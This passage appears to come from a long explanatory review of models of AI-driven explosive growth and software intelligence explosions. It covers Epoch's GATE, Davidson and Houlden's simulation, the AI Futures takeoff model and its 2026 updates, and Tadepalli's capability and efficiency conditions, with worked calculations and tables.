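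He also questions the idea of accumulating labour, since a company can switch AI workers on and off while it accumulates algorithms and specialised hardware. This is mostly a difference in terminology, because hardware and software limit the number of AI workers in GATE too. His request for more discussion of new tasks matters more for the results. If the economy keeps creating tasks that only people can do, the share left to people may never approach zero, in which case the fastest growth in the table would not happen.

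Golub partly defends the use of a planner, since private investors in sufficiently complete markets would make the same choices, apart from the spillovers of research. But he notes that research can also cause harm that companies don't pay for, including dangerous weapons and political instability. The R&D wedge represents only the benefits that companies fail to capture, so it can't show whether society would want them to invest less.

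Other critics consider GATE too conservative. It has no growth in general productivity, so AI scientists never improve medicine, materials or farming. Epoch left out this growth partly because, with research automated, many settings would lead to a finite-time singularity with unlimited consumption, and the planner's problem would no longer have a usable solution.

A software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, where software improves rapidly while the economy grows normally, is also impossible in GATE. Research depends on spending, with an r of only 0.44, so software can improve by several powers of ten in a year only if spending grows even faster. Potlogea and Ho say this would require absurd rates of economic growth, such as more than 1,000% a year. GATE's explosive growth therefore comes from building many AI workers, and doubts about recursive self-improvement don't weaken this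 result.

### Scenarios without a probability

Epoch AI doesn't publish a probability of explosive growth from GATE. In the documentation for the online version, Epoch says the results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't its own forecasts. It considers GATE most useful for qualitative patterns and warns that the numbers are much less reliable. For some settings, the program may fail to find the planner's best choice, so Epoch advises users to check surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

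Users can load sets of inputs at their 5th, 50th or 95th percentiles, but this doesn't give the corresponding percentiles for growth. If five inputs were independent and each had a 5% chance of being at least as extreme as its preset value, the chance of all five being that extreme would be about one in three million.

Potlogea and Ho report significant accelerations "more often than not" in their simulations. They didn't draw the inputs from probability distributions, so the phrase doesn't describe a share of random draws. They conclude that people who are very confident either way are probably wrong, such as those who give a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth of more than 30% a year is possible by the end of the century.

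This conclusion is cautious and compatible with almost any view. GATE supports it best against economists who think a few unautomated tasks would keep growth close to normal, because growth in the simulations accelerates well before AI can do everything. GATE is less useful for choosing between a 10% and a 90% chance of explosive growth, since that depends largely on whether full automation is possible and how quickly companies would adopt it, and both are assumptions in the model.

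## How fast and how large is a software-only explosion in simulation?

GATE can't produce rapid software progress in an economy that grows normally. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate that case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model leaves out the wider economy and holds computing power fixed. It starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In the simulation, nobody then pauses the work to check that it is safe or to let people catch up.

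They ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year or in four months. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power, and that software has been doubling every three months. A doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. With computing power fixed, all progress has to come from software, so one year of AI progress takes two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings. For scale, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT came out three years apart.

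### The inputs and their evidence

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. It equals λ multiplied by labour's share in research, and its median corresponds to a λ of 0.6 and a share of 0.5.

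In surveys, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour would initially speed up progress 10-fold when asked directly. Separate questions about each source of the gain gave 28-fold, and a question about working with less computing power gave 21-fold. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold, by multiplying the gain from 30 times as many researchers (30^0.3, or 2.8) by the gain from thinking 30 times as fast (30^0.5, or 5.5). The exponent for speed is larger because faster thinking doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all of these estimates, because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

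Their median estimate of r is 1.2. They start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 to include gains that the data miss, and then lower it to account for fixed hardware and worsening returns. Their range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6.

The least certain input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Some limit must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient training could become, and count each tenfold gain as one year of AI progress because effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

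They begin with human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. If the first AI to automate research needs 10^28 FLOP of training, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, and they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They then guess how far human learning itself falls short of the best possible:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
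|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 |

The first row comes from comparing the brain with language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. The other rows are mostly guesses that Davidson collected in interviews.

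Multiplying the rows gives a total gain of 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10^10, because 10^14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six factors of ten needed to match human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

### One run by hand

The program needs only a few lines of code. After each doubling of software, it calculates the length of the next one:

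next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

It then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit.

Take the median inputs, but round the limit to ten years of progress, or 80 doublings. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling from three months to 11 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. Meanwhile r falls by 1.2/80, or 0.015, to 1.185. Repeating these steps gives:

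| Years of AI progress so far | Software doublings | r | Next doubling takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.08 | 9 days | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 16 | 0.96 | 9 days | 5.0 months |
| 3 | 24 | 0.84 | 10 days | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 32 | 0.72 | 17 days | 10.8 months |
| 5 | 40 | 0.60 | 38 days | 17 months |
| 6 | 48 | 0.48 | 5 months | 36 months |

Progress accelerates for 14 doublings, until r drops below 1. At its fastest, software improves about ten times as quickly as before automation. After 45 doublings, a little over two years in, progress returns to its pre-automation pace. After 60 doublings, the next would take 20 years, so progress has practically stopped with a quarter of the distance to the limit remaining.

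The median run fits 4.3 years of AI progress into its first year, but the feedback loop contributes very little of that. If software had kept doubling every 11 days, the total would still have been four years. Most of the progress comes from a large one-time jump in research labour, whose effect lasts until improvements get too hard to find.

The assumption that r declines gradually matters much more. Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might worsen much sooner or hold up until software is close to its limit. If r stayed at 1.2 until the limit, the same inputs would produce all ten years of progress in just over ten months.

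### What the simulations found

The Monte Carlo simulation drew the distance to the limit from a uniform distribution and the other three inputs from log-uniform ones. These are the shares of runs:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and adopt the rounded figures as their own rough probabilities. In 2023, Davidson adjusted the outputs of his takeoff model for what it left out, but he and Houlden don't do that here. They use their judgement in choosing the inputs, such as the deliberately cautious initial speed-up. The figures apply only if AI fully automates AI research and nobody chooses to slow down.

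They don't publish a breakdown of how much each input contributes. The run above gives an idea, though. Changing one input at a time to the ends of its range gives these amounts of AI progress in the first year:

| Input | At its low end | At its high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Returns to research, r | 1.0 years | about 10 years |
| Distance to the limit | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
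| Effect of parallel researchers, p | 4.2 years | 4.3 years |

r has the largest effect, followed by the initial speed-up. Three years of progress within a year requires an average speed-up of only six, which many runs achieve without accelerating. Ten years of progress requires an average speed-up of 20 and a limit at least ten years of progress away. The limit is closer than that in 40% of the draws, so those runs can't reach ten years whatever their other inputs. About 30% of the remaining runs reach it.

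Two variants of the model test the effect of factors it leaves out. In one, the company has to train each new generation of AI from scratch, so it uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, but the results barely change.

The other variant lets AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year rises only to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years rises from 18% to 32%. Davidson explained that the increases come from changes to the model's inputs. Gradual automation should use up easy improvements early and leave less for later, and the main model already allows for this with a lower r and a closer limit. The variant removes both adjustments, with a median r of 1.7 and a median limit of 14 years, and this outweighs the effect of gradual automation itself. Davidson said the variant would give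 a slower explosion if the inputs were unchanged.

Holding computing power fixed makes the results more conservative. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson estimated that realistic growth in computing power would make the later part of the explosion two to three times as fast. He expected a smaller effect on total progress, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

### How far away are the limits?

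A critic in the same discussion asked why better learning algorithms should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 times or 3 million times, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. More broadly, the critic complained that a Monte Carlo simulation and a long paper make such guesses look better supported than they are.

Davidson agreed that this row was especially ungrounded and that the simulated range was too narrow. But he didn't consider this a flaw in the model, because anyone can enter a different range. He also thought dropping the simulation would have made the reasoning harder to check and the forecast worse.

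Another reader noticed that the gains in the table multiply to 10^14, not the 10^12 the paper originally gave. Davidson corrected the total, raised the upper end for gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16, and reran the model. The chance of at least three years of progress within a year hardly changed. The chance of at least ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of at least 15 years within four months went from about zero to about 10%. He called the wider range reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

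The paper's main argument against such large gains is that Epoch found the training efficiency of GPT-2-level models improved a hundredfold in three years, and it had no examples of much bigger gains. The same reader pointed out that this measures how little computing power developers need to reproduce an old ability, while the limit concerns how much more ability they can get from the same computing power. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument. He still doubted that r would stay above 1 through ten more tenfold gains, especially with fixed computing power for experiments.

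The 60% figure therefore doesn't depend much on the limits of software, but the 20% figure and the probabilities of more extreme outcomes do.

### Research taste in the AI Futures model

Davidson and Houlden convert every gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. This may understate what superhuman researchers could do, because they might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could come up with. Davidson answered that the conversion works if each further step in ability speeds up research by the same proportion, but he called it a big source of uncertainty.

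The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, models ability separately. Its December 2025 model gives AI "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The speed of progress depends on how many experiments a company runs and how much it learns from each one. AI gradually takes over coding, which lets the company run more experiments. As AI's research taste improves, it also replaces human researchers, starting with the weakest. Computing power keeps growing throughout.

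The model assumes that a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The taste of AI rises as a power of its effective compute. If training compute is fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, where S is software efficiency. With coding and experiments held constant too, the idea production function gives

growth rate of software ∝ S^(m−β)

Better taste can therefore accelerate progress on its own if m is greater than β, so m/β plays the role of r. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, a ratio of 0.79. With these values, each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations, whereas r starts above 1 in about 58% of Davidson and Houlden's draws.

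The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an automated coder to superintelligence. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between that person and the median professional.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Share of Lifland's simulations | Lifland's own probability |
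|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with huge amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs less computing power.

The 26% isn't comparable to Davidson and Houlden's 57%, because it is for a takeoff that starts before AI has automated all research and ends at a very demanding level of ability. A rougher comparison is possible using *AI 2027*, whose median forecast had AI going from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year. Davidson and Houlden tentatively estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. The AI Futures model gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast, but it includes growth in computing power.

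### The 2026 updates

The first update mostly changed when takeoff would start. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the research organisation METR measured faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the takeoff model to include the time needed to train new systems, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Evidence from a forthcoming test of research taste had the opposite effect, because it led Lifland to raise his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how much good taste is worth.

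Brendan Halstead, the third developer, adjusted his results by adding random limits on how long takeoff could last. Some runs could last no more than two, five or ten years, to allow for automated chip production. A quarter of runs had to last at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that researchers can't do in parallel. These limits are guesses, but they directly determine how often a very short or very long takeoff occurs.

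By November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, the forecasts had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of such AI in 2027 a little below 50%.

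### Criticism of the AI Futures model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to understand and sensitive to its assumptions. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do is easier or harder than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine this parameter's value, because it is unclear what it means for AI to complete a task that takes a person years. The August update partly addressed this by also estimating the arrival date from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.

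Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasts based on those trends predict dates that are too early. The gap would matter less for the speed of takeoff once an automated coder exists, because that speed depends more on research taste and computing power.

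The evidence on research taste is too weak given how central it is to the model. If the model's scale holds far beyond the human range, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much from each experiment. A survey of 12 people supports the scale between the median and top researchers, but nobody can check it at nine standard deviations.

Another objection is that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that old lessons become less useful as systems grow. If so, a shortage of computing power would slow both experiments and the improvement of taste, and the probability of a taste-driven explosion would be below 38%.

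Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters. It leaves out research taste and never lets AI automate quite all of the work, so software growth can't accelerate the way it does in a software intelligence explosion. Even so, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median run, and research output typically rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. Much of this increase comes from assumed growth in computing power, which Davidson and Houlden rule out. Kwa uses the model to predict dates and doesn't claim it can predict takeoff.

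## What if AI must become both more capable and cheaper to run?

Davidson and Houlden treat every gain in an AI system's ability as equivalent to adding more researchers of the same ability. Tadepalli objects that numbers can't substitute for talent in this way. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and by the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

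Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

"Computing power" here means only the hardware that runs AI researchers. It stays fixed, as does the number of human researchers. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as higher efficiency. For example, writing better code with the same computing power is equivalent to writing the same code with less computing power. In the model, quantity can therefore still replace quality within a task, but not across research as a whole.

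### Why neither can replace the other

Let L be the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks AI can do. X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. If people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, total research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table uses this formula with σ = 0.61 to show research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone:

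| Tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the first row, AI labour grows a hundredfold from the first column to the third, but research effort rises only from 4.3 to 5.8 because the tasks left to people limit it, just as they do in a partly automated economy.

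In the first column, by contrast, raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because there are still only eleven researchers for every original one. Greater capability lets AI labour spread over more tasks but doesn't increase the amount of it. Once AI's share of tasks exceeds its share of total labour, people move back into tasks that AI can do, and research effort equals L + X.

For an explosion, both limits have to rise quickly as technology advances. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology, A, raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ% (mu). The smaller human share raises the ceiling on research effort by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the slower of the two. If m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), research effort is proportional to A^m, and the idea production function gives

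growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λm−β)

Growth therefore keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ/(1−σ) > β

For example, take λ = β = 1 and σ = 0.61, so η must exceed 1 and μ must exceed 0.39. If η is 2 but μ is only 0.2, growth eventually falls by 29% with each doubling of technology, because the tasks people still do hold back growth. If μ is 1 but η is 0.8, growth eventually falls by 13% with each doubling, because there aren't enough AI researchers, and raising μ further wouldn't help.

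An explosion is therefore possible without the full automation that Forethought assumes, if the human share shrinks fast enough. The rate at which it shrinks is easier to study today than the date when AI will take over all the research.

### Turning the conditions into numbers

Nobody can observe η or μ directly because technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli avoids this problem with the same steady-growth assumption that the simple estimates of r use. If g_R is the growth rate of research staff and g_ν that of efficiency, the efficiency condition becomes

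efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of past research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires a factor of more than 2. This ratio is the usual r, except that efficiency here should be measured by the cost of running AI rather than training it.

The capability condition becomes

capability returns = k·s·g_h/((1−σ)·g_R)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
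|---|---|---|---|
| g_h | Growth of the length of tasks AI can do, in log points a year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| s | Share of that growth due to better software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k | How quickly the remaining work shrinks as AI handles longer tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |
| g_R | Growth of research staff, in log points a year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |

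Training runs can't keep getting larger on fixed hardware, so multiplying 1.93 by 0.46 removes the progress that came from larger runs. This leaves 0.89 log points a year. Multiplying by 1.31 gives the rate at which the human share of research shrinks, which is 1.16 log points, or about 69% a year. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the growth of the ceiling on research effort, which is 2.98 log points, or about 20-fold a year. Dividing by staff growth of 0.86 gives 3.47. Tadepalli reports 3.45, apparently because the paper uses less rounded inputs.

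Capability therefore seems to be improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Each doubling of past research raises the ceiling on research effort about 11-fold, but actual effort rises that much only if there is enough AI labour.

### Measuring automation with time horizons

The capability figure depends on METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is about four minutes for GPT-4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR gives each of 228 tasks a length based on how long a professional takes to do it.

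METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives the growth rate of 1.93. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, which would lower capability returns to about 2.3. Horizons for an 80% success rate have grown at the same pace, so the choice of a 50% success rate doesn't affect the result.

To convert time horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each task is weighted by the hours it takes, so an eight-hour task counts as much as eight one-hour tasks. Above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) (a Pareto tail). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people still do half the work when the horizon is four hours, they do 20% at eight hours,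 8% at sixteen and 3% at thirty-two.

To estimate k, Tadepalli uses the 96 METR software and research tasks that skilled professionals have completed under timed conditions. Three quarters of them take less than 1.3 hours, but tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the total time. Only 15 tasks are that long, and they provide all of the information about k. Including tasks longer than one hour brings the sample to 27 and lowers k to 0.52.

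None of the 96 tasks takes more than 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Leaving out the rest makes very long tasks seem rarer than they are, which probably makes k too high.

Another estimate also suggests that 1.31 is too high. Tadepalli gets an index of 1.74 when each of the 15 tasks counts equally. In a Pareto distribution, weighting tasks by their hours lowers the index by exactly one, because long tasks count for more, so 1.74 implies a k of 0.74. The two methods would agree in a large sample from a Pareto tail, so either 15 tasks are too few or the tail has a different shape. With k = 0.74, capability returns would be about 1.95.

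Capability returns fall below 1 if k is less than 0.38 and the other inputs keep their baselines. One comparison dataset, GDPval, implies a value that low. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and has an index of 1.34. The index is close to 1.31 but doesn't clearly support that figure, because it weights every task equally and Tadepalli warns that it isn't directly comparable. Subtracting one from the index gives a k of 0.34 and capability returns of 0.90. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, since it comes from only two points in the distribution and few of the tasks resemble AI research. But it makes the capability condition look less secure than the baseline of 3.45 suggests.

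### Are time horizons a good guide to real research?

METR's tasks have automatic scoring and clear goals, and they need little outside context. Real research is often messier. If the only effect of this messiness were to make AI's horizon ten times shorter on real work, capability returns wouldn't change, because they depend on how fast the horizon grows, not on its length.

Naam argues that growth is slower too. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. With the other inputs at their baselines, capability returns would fall to 1 only if the horizon's doubling time lengthened from 131 days to about 15 months. A few months of data from one company can't establish such a large slowdown, but these data are more relevant to research than a benchmark is.

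In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A company could measure automation more directly by listing its research tasks and recording which ones AI does. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how much of it AI had automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to test the link between time horizons and automation. Repeating the ratings with the same list of tasks would show how fast the human share shrinks, without assuming a Pareto tail.

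### Four estimates of efficiency progress

The efficiency condition is much closer to failing. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly AI has become more efficient at a fixed level of performance:

| What the estimate measures | Period | Log points a year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run language models | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
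| Computing power to train language models | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers | About a decade from 2012 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92. The first estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about running AI. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), inferred it from the falling price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the price fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval: 1.5 to 6.8).

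The data cover a small set of open models over a short period, and prices are only an indirect measure of computing power. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Some of that fall came from better hardware and changes in pricing. Developers also used more computing power in training to make models cheaper to run, which would be harder to repeat if hardware were fixed.

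The next two estimates measure training directly. They are close to the first, which is mildly reassuring, but better training efficiency doesn't necessarily make AI cheaper to run.

The lowest estimate is much lower than the others because it leaves out most of the improvements. In another study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a 2.6-fold gain that applies at every scale. The full gain is about 0.80 log points a year, close to the other estimates, while the 2.6-fold gain is 0.09.

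The right figure for a software explosion depends on how fixed hardware would affect the scale-dependent gains. Some of these gains came from applying known methods to ever larger training runs, and those would stop. But researchers could still discover methods that work especially well at today's scale, and the 0.09 figure excludes gains from these too. On this evidence, the relevant rate probably lies between 0.09 and 0.80, which would put efficiency returns below 1.

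The simulation barely represents this disagreement. Tadepalli draws efficiency growth from a log-normal distribution whose width is an average of the uncertainty each source reports for its own estimate. The gap between the sources' estimates doesn't widen the distribution, so the simulation almost never draws a value near 0.09, even though that estimate has a sixth of the weight.

### How often do both conditions hold?

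Tadepalli's 200,000 draws divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only capability is too slow | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. The 95% interval for capability returns runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so even the capability condition isn't certain to hold.

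Both conditions hold at the baseline values, but an explosion occurs in slightly less than half of the draws because either condition can fail and the simulation is less favourable to capability than the baseline. More than 70% of the drawn values of k are below 1.31, and more than 70% of those of σ are below 0.61, so the median for capability returns is only 2.01. Whether an explosion occurs depends on the lower of the two returns, which has a median of 0.99.

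Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of draws. This comparison doesn't depend on staff growth, because both ratios have the same denominator. But a lower k would make capability the bottleneck more often.

Efficiency growth has the largest first-order Sobol index, at 0.45. The index is 0.11 for staff growth, 0.02 each for k and σ, 0.01 for the software share, and about zero for horizon growth.

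The input ranges explain most of this pattern. In the slowest fifth of draws, efficiency grows by less than about 0.66 log points a year, while research staff grow by at least 0.64. Efficiency can almost never grow as fast as staff, so an explosion occurs in 0% of these draws. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows by more than about 1.29, while staff grow by at most 1.15. The efficiency condition therefore always holds, and an explosion occurs in 85% of these draws, while the other 15% fail the capability condition.

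Staff growth can affect whether the efficiency condition holds only when efficiency growth is between 0.64 and 1.15, which is one reason efficiency growth interacts with the other inputs. Horizon growth matters little in the simulation because its range is narrow and the capability condition usually holds anyway. Time horizons could still be important, because the simulation doesn't cover a slowdown in their growth as large as the one Naam suggests is possible.

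In principle, the draws should also not be completely independent. The software share of horizon growth, s, comes from an estimate that algorithms improve by 1.27 log points a year, while the efficiency baseline is 0.92. Both describe progress in software, so if one is too high, the other probably is too. The simulation can still combine rapid efficiency growth with a low software share, or the reverse.

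Rapid progress doesn't require sustained acceleration, so the 51% of draws without an explosion are not all cases of slow progress.

Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. At the baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough, however fast capability improved. But estimates of efficiency growth differ more than tenfold, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a 6% cut had worked.

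### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave open how much that matters.

The model also doesn't include the superhuman research taste that can drive an explosion in the AI Futures model, so Tadepalli's result doesn't rule out an explosion by that route. If an AI chose research directions better than any person could, this would count only as higher efficiency on that one task.

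The model also excludes full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer matter and only efficiency returns would have to exceed 1, as they do in 56% of draws. Tadepalli thinks that case needs a different model.

The data also come from different periods. The staff growth figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other efficiency estimates go back to 2012. If research staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing efficiency growth from those years by recent staff growth underestimates the returns.

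The closest thing to a reply so far seems to be the same author's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), which considers the missing input in a different setting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

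The follow-up uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applying it to the October model makes the efficiency condition much harder to meet. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.3 log points a year for compute growth, past research input grew by 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.3, or 1.06 log points a year. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by this gives a ratio of 0.87. With hardware fixed, AI can expand only the labour part, so the ratio falls to 0.48. To reach the threshold, efficiency would have to grow by more than 1.92 log points a year, about twice the baseline rate.

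Better software might also let the same hardware run more experiments. Counting that benefit in both the past and the future raises the ratio to about 0.63, which is still too low.

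## How do automation speed and links between sectors change the result?

Tadepalli holds hardware and human staff fixed, so software progress can accelerate only through better software. Over several years, neither hardware nor staff would stay fixed. Better AI could help design chips and produce goods, and economic growth could fund more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and colleagues, combines these links in one growth model, where "explosive" means faster than exponential.

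### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so AI labour depends on software efficiency and the quality of each chip. AI does all software research, with returns r of 0.6. Doubling AI labour then improves software by 0.6 doublings. This adds to AI labour, which improves software by another 0.36 doublings, then 0.22, and so on. These gains add up to 1.5 doublings, so the feedback loop dies out.

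Returns to hardware research are much higher, at about 5. The paper's main condition combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1), so if AI does only 12% of the tasks, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 0.12 doublings and improves chips by 5 × 0.12, or 0.6 doublings. Because this is less than one doubling, the gains in this loop also shrink with each round.

If the software and chip feedback loops run at once, each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.6 further doublings through software and 0.6 through chips, or 1.2 in total. Those 1.2 doublings lead to another 1.44, and then 1.73, so growth accelerates, which neither loop could achieve alone.

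### The condition for the whole economy

Two more links run through output. AI can do research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, called general research below, and it can produce goods and services directly. Either way output rises, and the economy spends part of the gain on chips. In a simplified version of the model, growth keeps accelerating if

r_S·α_S + r_H·α_H + (r_G/w)·α_G + α_Y > 1

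| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α_S, α_H, α_G | Share of tasks that AI does in software, hardware and general research | varies |
| α_Y | Share of labour tasks that AI does in production | varies |
| r_S | Returns to software research | 1 |
| r_H | Returns to hardware research | 5 |
| r_G | Returns to general research | 0.32 |
| w | Labour's share of income | 0.6 |

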